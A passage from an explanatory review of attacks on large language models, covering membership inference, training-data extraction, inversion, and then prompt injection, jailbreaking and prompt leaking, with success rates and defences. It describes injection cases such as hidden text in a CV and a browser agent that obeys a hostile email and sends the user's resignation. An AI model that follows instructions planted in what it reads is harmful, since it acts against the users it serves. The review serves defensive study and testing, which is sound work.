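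Experiments on text give little support to the claim by De Maio and colleagues that these attacks are especially effective early in training. Deng and colleagues recovered 49% of the tokens in short sentences from a pre-trained model, compared with 34% from the same model with random weights. When Balunović and colleagues attacked an already fine-tuned version of BERT, their ROUGE-1 score on short sentences fell only from 89.6 to 85.8. A hospital that starts from a fully trained model should not expect this to make its gradients much safer.

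## Can anyone tell what a model was trained on, or get it back?

An attacker without access to gradients may still be able to query the finished model, either to decide whether a particular text was in its training data (membership inference) or to recover the text itself (extraction). Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that the two attacks need different knowledge. A membership attacker already has the candidate text, while an extractor may have only the beginning of a text and needs some way to check that the output is genuine training data.

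### How a text gives itself away

Training reduces a model's loss on the texts in the training set, so the model tends to be more confident on text it has seen. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The simplest attack picks a threshold and calls the text a member, meaning part of the training data, if its loss falls below that threshold.

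A low loss can have other causes, though. Any competent model can easily predict a standard legal disclaimer, even if that copy was not in its training data. Most attacks therefore try to correct for how hard the text is to predict. One compares the loss with that of a second model, called a reference model. Another divides the loss by the compressed file size of the text, and a third compares the loss on the text with the loss on slightly altered copies. Min-K% uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, on the theory that unseen text contains more very unlikely tokens.

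The strongest attacks train many reference models, some with the candidate text in their data and some without, and check which group the target model resembles. This takes a lot of compute, and the attacker needs data much like the target's own. Das and colleagues say it is unrealistic in many cases to assume the attacker has such data.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose researchers test an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and it flags 30 members and 10 non-members. Its true positive rate is 3% at a false positive rate of 1%. Random guessing would give equal rates, so the attack catches three times as many members as chance would. Researchers usually set the threshold to give a chosen false positive rate, then report the share of members the attack catches.

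The same attack is only 51% accurate, because it is right about 30 members and 990 non-members out of 2,000 texts. But three-quarters of the texts it flags as members are members, so it still compromises the privacy of the 30 people concerned. Many papers instead report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones with so many false alarms that no attacker would use them.

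Testing on equal numbers of members and non-members can make an attack look more dangerous than it is. Suppose an attack flags 3% of members and 1% of non-members. If only 1,000 of 100,000 candidate texts were members, it would produce 30 correct flags and 990 wrong ones, so only about 3% of its flags would be right. Baidoo and Diboo (2026) make a similar criticism of balanced test sets in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* and argue that neither accuracy nor AUC is enough.

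### Near-chance results

Duan and colleagues ran five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training data, the Pile, is public and has a separate test portion, so they could take members from the training portion and non-members from the test portion of the same sources. On a sample of the whole Pile, the best attack on the largest model reached an AUC of 0.558, and the simple loss attack reached 0.513. Of the seven individual sources they tried, only GitHub code gave any attack an AUC above 0.6.

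A single document may leave little trace because pre-training covers an enormous amount of text and goes through it about once. Attacks worked better on models that had made more passes over the same data, which supports this explanation.

The other explanation is that non-members are seldom entirely new to the model. In the average non-member Wikipedia text, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with an overlap of 20% or less, the loss attack's AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666. They warn against using this filter as a test, since it picks non-members for being unlike the training data. Overlap also can't fully explain the results, because GitHub had an average overlap of 76.9% and was still the easiest source to attack.

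A text usually counts as a member of the training data only if that exact text was in it. Duan and colleagues replaced one random token in texts from the training data and reran an attack, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real non-members as members. The attack flagged under 1% of the altered texts. That was correct by the strict definition, but a medical note with one wrong word reveals nearly everything the original does, so a privacy auditor who relied on such a test could miss the leak.

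### Tests that measured the date

Other papers had reported much better AUCs, around 0.8. In many cases, the model's developers had published no test portion, so the researchers had to assemble the two groups afterwards. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages dated 2023 or later, so an attack can score well on it by recognising recent news.

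Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how much this matters by building classifiers that don't use the model at all. On WikiMIA, a program that only checked whether a text mentioned any date from 2023 onwards beat the best published attack, and a classifier based on word counts did far better. These model-free classifiers beat the published attacks on all eight test sets tried, though sometimes by a small margin. Four of the eight are shown here.

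| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Classifier that never saw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Gutenberg (books) | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, one month apart | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The last row comes from an attempt to fix the problem by taking members from February 2023 and non-members from March. The two sets still differed because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. Papers from that month were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or a term from one conference's template.

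Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, found strong differences of this kind in all six test sets they examined, which more than ten papers had used. They recommend, among other things, splitting the data at random before training, or planting random unique sequences in it. The published attacks may still work, but their scores on these test sets are no evidence of it, since the attacks could have been distinguishing texts by date.

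*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the training run to make a fair comparison. Developers shuffle their data before training, so the texts used before any given point are of the same kind as those used after it. If the developer saved a copy of the model at that point, the earlier texts can serve as members and the later ones as non-members. Classifiers without access to the model scored between 0.490 and 0.505 on this split, as guessing should.

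Six published attacks on Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters scored between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly above chance. At a 1% false positive rate, one attack identified 2.5% of members (texts in the training data) on the smallest model, but 0.6% on the largest. The *CheckMIABench* paper also criticises the test set that Duan and colleagues released, because they removed non-members that resembled members but did not filter the members in an equivalent way. That flaw should have made the attacks look better, so it hardly explains their low scores.

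### Stronger attacks

The attacks in these tests were fairly cheap, and perhaps a better one would have succeeded. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, went to great expense to find out. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 reference models in each main attack. A random half of the texts went into each model's training set, so members and non-members differed only by chance. (Baidoo and Diboo list this study among those that assembled their test data afterwards, which is a mistake.)

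The attack clearly beat guessing, so attacks that used less compute had failed partly because of their own limitations. But it was still not very good. Among models trained for a single pass on an amount of text suited to their size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The 1-billion-parameter model's AUC was 0.553. Scores did not rise or fall steadily with size, so it is risky to extend them to commercial models many times larger.

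Repeating the training data made more difference. The attack's AUC against a model of 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten. Hayes and colleagues also found that longer texts, and texts seen near the end of training, were easier to identify. However, retraining the target model with the data in a different order could reverse the verdict on a single text, which makes such a verdict harder to use as evidence in a dispute.

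An outsider could hardly carry out this attack, because it requires training over a hundred models on data like the target's. It is more useful as an upper bound on how well methods that need less compute can perform, or as a way for a developer to audit a small model.

*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reported higher scores for an attack that trains a copy of the model further and then measures how well it reconstructs the candidate text. The attack requires the model's weights. Its AUC was 0.606 on a Wikipedia test designed to reduce date differences, 0.784 on BookMIA, and 0.924 on arXiv papers with a version of Olmo 3. The Wikipedia figure is the most believable, because a classifier without access to any model had already reached 0.914 on BookMIA, and the arXiv papers outside the training data were all newer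 than those in it. The gain from about 0.5 to 0.6 on the harder Wikipedia test is still real progress if the remaining date differences don't account for it.

Testing many documents at once is another way to strengthen a faint signal. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on LLMs, but only when many documents are tested together, much as a coin's slight bias shows only over many tosses. This may help a publisher who wants to know whether a developer used its whole catalogue, but it is much less useful to an attacker with one patient's record.

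### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning data lacks most of the conditions that protect pre-training data. The dataset is small, and the model is often trained on it several times. The attacker may also have an excellent reference model, because many companies fine-tune a base model that anyone can download.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their base models in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for three passes over 10,000 short Wikipedia passages. At a false positive rate of 1%, their attack identified 66.3% of the passages used in training, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method. At a rate of 0.1%, it identified 14.0%.

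The fine-tuning method made a large difference. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, whereas LoRA trains only small added matrices. The following rates are all for the same collection of news articles, at a 1% false positive rate.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 99.0% | 17.6% |

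LoRA reduced the attack's success on the smallest model almost to chance. It protected Llama 2 much less, and the attack still identified members at more than 17 times the rate of guessing. The protection was weaker on short news items, where the attack identified 46.7% of members from a LoRA-tuned Llama 2. A hospital that chooses LoRA to save money also gets some privacy, but it should test its own model before relying on that.

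These attacks depend heavily on access to the base model. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) attacked two fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in several missing tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. The average AUCs were 0.902 and 0.942 with the version from before fine-tuning as a reference, and 0.609 and 0.638 without it. A company can make these attacks harder by keeping its base model secret or not revealing which one it used. Ilić and colleagues also assume that the attacker can see token probabilities, which many services do not return.

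The surveys could be clearer about this contrast. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal cite Duan and colleagues and accept that modern LLMs are hard to attack this way. But they have a single entry for membership inference and describe its usual mechanism as overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely. That description fits a model trained for several passes over a few thousand records much better than one trained about once on trillions of tokens. The earlier hospital example, in which membership alone reveals a disease, is the more dangerous case because the hospital fine-tuned its model on the patients' records.

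### Getting the text back

In this literature, memorisation means that a model has kept enough of a training text to reproduce it or otherwise reveal it. Extraction attacks try to make the model reproduce such text. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal divide them into targeted and untargeted attacks. In a targeted attack, the attacker knows the beginning of a text, such as the first line of a private email, and tries to get the model to complete it. In an untargeted attack, the attacker will accept any memorised text.

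Researchers measure memorisation in two ways. To measure discoverable memorisation, they give the model the start of a text from its training data and see whether it produces the rest. Extractable memorisation is what an attacker can get out without a prompt taken from the training data. The first measure suits a developer, who has the training data and can test it systematically. An attacker often has a harder task, because they still have to find out whether a fluent paragraph from the model is a real document or an invention.

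Models do not return the same answer every time, so the number of attempts matters too. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

Hayes and colleagues tested the 1,000 texts that their strong attack had rated most likely to be members of one model's training data. Of these, 713 were members, where guessing would have found about 500. They then measured how likely the model was to continue each text correctly, given its first 50 tokens. For the most extractable member, the chance was roughly 1 in 100,000 per attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success.

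An attacker may be able to tell that a model was trained on a text without being able to extract it. Membership inference looks for a change in the text's probability, whereas extraction needs the probability itself to be high. Training might make a long passage a thousand times more likely and still leave it far too unlikely ever to appear. Conversely, a model may reproduce a famous speech perfectly because hundreds of pages quote it, but that would not show whether any particular page was in the training data. A model that resists one of these attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to the other.

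According to Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, extraction works best on text that is rare, duplicated or over-represented in the training data. Books probably come up so often in this research because their text is repeated in training data. Das, Zhang and Tramèr note that the members in BookMIA are books that earlier work had shown GPT-3 had memorised. Hayes and colleagues cite 2025 research that extracted pieces of copyrighted books from models with public weights.

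Some models reproduce little of a book's text. Yin and colleagues had Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, continue passages from the BookMIA members 32 times each, and counted how many of the true continuation's phrases of three or more tokens appeared in the output. The best of the 32 tries covered 4.9% of them on average, and 5.7% after the researchers trained the model further. That is far from a readable copy, but an average can hide a few passages that the model has memorized. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so the figure is a poor guide to the larger models that companies sell now.

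### Personal information

Extracted text does the most damage when it contains someone's address or medical history. Such details are common on the web, where pre-training data largely comes from. *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies often fine-tune on health records and similar material. It also counts what users type into a chatbot as a source of personal data, since the operator may store it and later use it to develop its models.

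When an assistant produces a person's telephone number, the model may have memorised it, or the software may have retrieved it from a document that the user had no right to see. The number could also have come from the system prompt or another user's stored conversation, or the model may have made up a plausible number that belongs to a stranger. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang insist that any privacy test should specify where the data was, because a measure against memorisation does not prevent careless retrieval. This distinction is easy to lose in surveys that, like the one by Das and colleagues, put all leaks of personal information under one heading.

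A model can also infer private facts that nobody gave it. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 guessed Reddit users' personal attributes from their comments. Its first guess was right 84% of the time, and its first three guesses included the right answer 95.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues discuss this result under leakage, but it comes from ordinary reading comprehension, which developers are trying to improve, and not from memorisation. The model would do just as well on comments written after its training ended, and removing a person from the training data would not protect them.

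### Inverting models and embeddings

In the formal version of model inversion that Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give, an attacker $A$ sees the output $F(x)$ for some input $x$ and tries to infer a hidden attribute $z$ of that input. The attack's success is

$$G = P[A(F(x)) = z]$$

For example, an attacker might use a model's risk score for a patient, and the model's confidence in that score, to infer whether the patient smokes. A high $G$ isn't alarming by itself, because if 90% of the patients smoke, an attacker who ignores the model and always answers "yes" will be right 90% of the time. Only the improvement over 90% counts as a leak.

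The category's boundaries are unclear. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal also include attacks that reconstruct whole training texts, which are hard to separate from extraction, and attacks that use gradients, which belong with gradient leakage.

They state in their summary of defences that no specific defence against model inversion is known, but their section on the attack mentions research in which adding some noise turned a highly invertible model into a highly non-invertible one. The 2015 paper by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart that they cite for the attack also has "Basic Countermeasures" in its title. Perhaps they meant that nobody has shown a defence to work reliably on large language models, which may well be true. As written, the claim is wrong, and readers might not bother to look for a defence because of it.

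In embedding inversion, the attacker starts from a stolen embedding $e$. If $\varphi$ is the function that turns a text into an embedding, the aim is to find the text whose own embedding points most nearly in the same direction:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x'} \cos(\varphi(x'), e)$$

An attacker with access to the embedding model's internals can search directly for the text that produced an embedding. An attacker who can only query the model can train a second model to turn embeddings back into words. Some attacks of this second type recover the words but not their order, which may still expose private information if the words include a name and a disease.

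Text can be exposed through its embeddings even if it was never in any model's training data, so an organisation that has never trained a model can still be at risk. Researchers have proposed masking part of each embedding as a defence. More simply, the organisation can guard its embeddings as carefully as the files they came from.

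## What is prompt hacking, and why does it persist?

Prompt hacking is the surveys' umbrella term for attacks that work through the text a model reads. An attacker who can only query a finished model may use it to change what the model does, rather than to find out what it was trained on. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal class prompt hacking as one kind of adversarial input, an idea that comes from image recognition.

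### From altered pictures to misleading text

To make an image classifier fail, an attacker can calculate how its error changes with each pixel, then shift every pixel in the direction that increases the error. Limiting the size of each shift keeps the picture looking the same to a person.

Researchers first blamed this weakness on overfitting and on how far neural networks depart from simple straight-line behaviour. According to Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, later work traced it mainly to the opposite property, linearity. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights $w_i$, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The largest possible change in the score is

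$$\max_{|\eta_i| \le \varepsilon} \sum_i w_i \eta_i = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

where $\eta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$. With 10,000 pixels and an average weight of size 0.1, changing each pixel by 0.01 can move the score by 10. Each change is tiny, but they all push the same way.

Tokens are discrete, so attackers on language models add or replace whole ones, which a person can usually see. In an untargeted attack, any wrong output will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular output, $y_{\text{target}}$, and looks for tokens to add to the input text $T$ so that

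$$F(T_{\text{trigger}}\,T) = y_{\text{target}}$$

A universal trigger does this for many different texts at once. The attacker looks for the added tokens that make the average loss on the target output as small as possible:

$$\arg\min_{T_{\text{adv}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[L\big(y_{\text{target}}, F(T_{\text{adv}}\,T)\big)\right]$$

Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe universal triggers as phrases in the training data, which would make them a form of backdoor. But in their formula, only $T_{\text{adv}}$ varies and the model's weights stay fixed, so the attack requires no access to training.

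An attacker who has the weights can adjust the token embeddings directly instead of choosing words. The adjusted embeddings usually match no real words, so nobody could type them into a chat window. This attack matters for models that anyone can download, but much less for hosted services. Models that accept images as well as text bring back the original problem, because the attacker can again alter pixels.

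### Who attacks whom

Most prompt hacking needs no such calculation, since the attacker can write ordinary sentences. The surveys disagree about whether jailbreaking and prompt injection are comparable categories, but the two attacks are easy to tell apart by who carries them out and whom they harm.

| Attack | Goal | Usual attacker | Usual victim | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | Output that safety training is meant to prevent | The user | The developer, and anyone the output harms | The user's messages |
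| Direct prompt injection | Replacing the application's task with another | The user | The application's operator | The user's input |
| Indirect prompt injection | Making the application act on an outsider's instructions | The author of something the application reads | The user | A document, email, web page or tool result |
| Prompt leaking | Learning the hidden system prompt | The user | The application's developer | The user's messages and the model's replies |

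Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal define prompt hacking as exploiting weaknesses in a model's alignment. This definition fits jailbreaking better than injection. If a translation tool writes a poem because the text it was given contains an instruction to write one, the tool has followed the wrong person's instruction, but its output isn't unethical.

Indirect injection is the most worrying of the four for ordinary users because it may harm them without their doing anything wrong or noticing the attack. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could use to extract data without any action by the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 points out that one hostile page can affect every agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose victims individually.

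Prompt leaking is hard to prevent because every token a model produces depends on all the text before it, including the hidden system prompt. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal cite research that recovered hidden prompts from the model's next-token probabilities alone, and conclude that developers shouldn't treat system prompts as secrets. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider the damage from a leak slight if the prompt gives only general guidance on behaviour, but serious if it contains passwords, private data or details of security rules. Developers can avoid most of the harm by keeping that sensitive information out of the prompt.

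### The injected task

The definition of prompt injection that Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal use comes from Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*. A user wants an application to carry out a target task, which consists of an instruction $s^t$ and some data $x^t$. The application joins the two and sends them to the model $f$, which returns

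$$f(s^t \oplus x^t)$$

where $\oplus$ means placing one text after the other. The attacker has a different task in mind, the injected task, with its own instruction $s^e$ and data $x^e$. An attack $\mathcal{A}$ is any method of combining these with the original data to produce compromised data:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{A}(x^t, s^e, x^e)$$

The application then sends $s^t \oplus \tilde{x}$ to the model without detecting any difference. The attack succeeds if the model carries out the injected task instead of the target task.

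Suppose someone asks a model to summarise a web page about pruning roses, and the page's author has left in a note asking a colleague for a list of five garden birds. The instruction to summarise is $s^t$, the article is $x^t$, the request for a list is $s^e$, and its subject, garden birds, can serve as $x^e$. The article with the note in it is $\tilde{x}$. A good summariser would describe the article and ignore the note, or perhaps mention it. If the model lists five birds, it has performed the injected task. The mechanism is the same as in a deliberate attack, even though nobody intended one here.

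The attacker in this account controls the data but not the instruction, and the model has not been tampered with. Liu, Jia and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows an LLM is involved but doesn't know which one or what the instruction says. A job applicant could meet these conditions by adding text to a CV that an employer's screening tool will read. If the text were white on a white background, a human reader wouldn't see it, but software that extracts text from the file would still pick it up.

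"Instead of the target task" is too narrow. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that does fit the phrase. When asked to write an out-of-office reply, a browser agent came across a hostile email, sent the user's resignation to the chief executive, and never wrote the reply. But an attacker who wants to stay hidden would prefer the agent to do both tasks, so that the user gets a normal answer and has no reason to investigate. Li and Fung allow for this by describing an assistant that may follow the injected instruction as well as giving its summary.

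### Why separating instructions from data is so hard

Li and Fung compare prompt injection to SQL injection, as do Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. When a visitor types a name into a website's search box, the site's software builds a command containing the name. If the software pastes the text in unchanged, a visitor can type something that the database will treat as part of the command, and may be able to read or change the whole database.

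Parameterised queries solve this problem. The software sends the database a command with a marked gap, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for that gap. Because the command is already fixed, the database handles the visitor's text only as a value, whatever it contains.

Both attacks exploit the same mistake, joining trusted instructions to untrusted text. However, David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has the same kind of remedy. An LLM has no separate place for values, so the instruction to summarise and the note about birds both reach it as tokens, and it uses all of them to predict the next one.

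Developers can mark which part of a prompt is data, or train the model to give their own instructions priority. But the markers are also tokens, and the training makes the model more likely to follow those instructions without guaranteeing that it will. David C therefore prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its special permissions for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can only limit the damage from an LLM.

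Another difficulty is that users sometimes want a model to follow instructions in the data. A database never needs to run a command that a customer typed into an address field, but an assistant may have to read a colleague's email and do what the colleague asks. OpenAI advises users of its browser agent against broad requests, such as telling it to review their emails and take any action needed, because these make it easier for hostile content to influence the agent. Separating instructions from data would not be enough to handle such a request safely, because the agent would also have to decide whose instructions to follow.

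### Why safety training leaves gaps

Jailbreaking has a different cause. The instructions come from the user, and the model is supposed to follow the user's instructions, so it has to distinguish acceptable requests from unacceptable ones.

Li and Fung report two explanations from Wei and colleagues. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to be helpful and follow instructions and to be harmless. The model can do both for most requests, but an attacker can write one where following the instructions leads towards a harmful answer. The model then has to give up one aim, and sometimes it gives up harmlessness.

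The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more languages, formats and subjects than the smaller set of examples used in safety training. A model may therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual form but fail to refuse it because its safety training included nothing similar.

More varied safety training should narrow the second gap, though the training has to keep up as models learn to understand more. It would not remove the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A model that refused every doubtful request would be hard to jailbreak but of little use to a nurse who asks about overdoses.

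Research on Weak-to-Strong, an attack that manipulates a model's token probabilities, suggests another explanation. It found that the predictions of safe and unsafe models differ most in the first few tokens of an answer. Safety training may therefore mainly teach a model how to begin a refusal and change little else about its behaviour. These explanations could all be partly right, and Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal say that researchers still debate how jailbreaks work.

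### Why one model can have several success rates

Published success rates for prompt injection vary enormously, even for a single model. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, illustrates this.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm | 1 | 4.7% |
| Same benchmark | 10 | 33.6% |
| Same benchmark | 100 | 63% |
| Anthropic's browser test, with no added safeguards | 100 per test environment | 8.0% of attacks |
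| Same browser test, with improved safeguards | 100 per test environment | 1.4% of attacks |
| Public competition | about 12,000 in total | 0.5% of attempts |

The first three figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and give the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic measured the share of individual browser attacks that succeeded. The competition also counted individual attempts, including those of beginners. The tests also differed in difficulty, so a low figure from one doesn't contradict a high figure from another.

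### What the public competition found

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the competition, which Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI security institutes. After the organisers removed exact duplicates, there were 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (about 3.2%) succeeded. A successful attack had to make an agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of this in the agent's final answer.

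Every model failed some of the time. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts. At least one attack worked against that model in all 37 scored scenarios, compared with 13 for Claude Opus 4.5. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, so the participants had not run out of working attacks when the competition ended.

The need for concealment lowered the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of these also passed the test of the final answer. On the other hand, the participants could see the whole conversation in which their text would appear and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. They did not study attacks that build up over several turns, which might succeed more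 often.

The organisers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. The attacks that worked on Opus seem to exploit something all these models share. General ability was a poor guide to resistance, since its correlation with the attack success rate was weak ($r = -0.31$) and could easily have arisen by chance.

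The total of 8,648 overstates how many different attacks people found. One participant wrote a group of 63 almost identical texts that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated. In the research Zorz covers, training on more injection attacks made agents easier to hijack.

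### How newer models do

Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, did much better than its predecessors. Anthropic tested it on 1,130 attacks from a newer Gray Swan competition with 28 scenarios, choosing attacks that had worked on many models. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of success with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, the chance was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3.1% with one attempt), and 43.9% for the weakest GPT-5.6 version.

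Anthropic ran this comparison itself, so the results warrant some caution, though it tested its own models without added safeguards and its rivals' models with any safeguards that their public services include. If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had the same independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The reported figure was only 20.0%, which suggests that the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, so an average rate is a poor guide to the risk in any particular use of a model.

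Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against attackers who use the results of earlier attacks to improve later ones, because a model can resist a fixed set of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. The table gives results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. A scenario counts as broken if any attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 5: successful attempts | Opus 5: scenarios broken | Opus 5 with added safeguards | Opus 4.8: scenarios broken |
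|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 | 81 of 129 |

Progress within 2026 has been striking. According to VentureBeat, in a similar February test of Claude Opus 4.6 involving control of a computer's screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so the tests may well have had the same number of scenarios. Progress has also been uneven. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers more capable than Opus 5 in several areas, was compromised in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios without safeguards, far more than Opus 5.

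OpenAI's newer models have improved too. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones in OpenAI's own tests, published in October 2026. About 29 in every thousand indirect injections therefore succeeded, but comparing this rate with Anthropic's would require knowing how many attempts each attacker had and how hard the attacks were. OpenAI describes another recent model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

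In November, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark based on long office tasks, reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor says had withstood every other known benchmark. PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in such findings, but a single working attack is enough to show that a model is vulnerable.

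Jailbreaking is harder to score because people disagree about what counts as success. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the objection is reasonable in principle, since getting past a refusal does little harm if the information is easy to find elsewhere.

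Tests that allow only one message can also be too easy. In Anthropic's tests on election abuse, Opus 5 declined all 300 harmful requests sent as single messages. It responded appropriately 91% of the time across 120 longer conversations, in which a simulated user gradually pushed for more.

### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

David C thinks that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams that target people. It also said that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult, but that it expects to keep reducing the risk by finding attacks before outsiders do.

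The results for Opus 5 led to more optimistic claims. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, whom Willison (2026) quotes, called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully", a claim that is well supported. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, went further and is premature. The score of zero depended on added safeguards, and finding no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 2% in similar scenarios.

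David C's argument is about guarantees, so a low success rate doesn't refute it. A parameterised query protects a database however many times an attacker tries. An agent with a 0.2% chance of failure per hostile page would follow the instructions on about 20 of every 10,000 such pages. The true number could be much lower, because real attackers usually know less about their targets than the testers did, and repeated attempts may give them away. But attackers can also choose the scenarios where a model is weakest, which could raise the number.

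How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Following a stray instruction does little harm if the application can only write summaries, but it may do serious harm if the application can also read private files and send email. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker could directly use every tool the model controls. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, an LLM may be the wrong technology for it.

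## How do prevention-based defences work?

A prevention-based defence keeps a model doing its intended task during an attack. A detection-based defence recognises the attack so that the application can block it or a person can investigate. For example, if an assistant has to summarise an email that contains a hostile instruction, successful prevention gives the user an ordinary summary, while successful detection gives a warning and perhaps no summary.

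### Where prevention ends

Liu, Jia and colleagues define prevention of prompt injection as rewriting the instruction or preprocessing the data so that the application still completes the user's task. They define detection as deciding whether the data is compromised. They add that an attacker can still deny service to a user whose application only detects attacks, because the application can't finish the task without recovering the clean data, and they found no methods for doing so.

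Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal define prevention, for attacks of every kind, as rewriting the instruction or preprocessing the data in a prompt. Four of their ten preventive defences (embedding purification, dimensional masking, differential privacy and fine-tuning) do neither. Similarly, their definition of detection refers to compromised prompts, but one of the detection methods they list searches training data.

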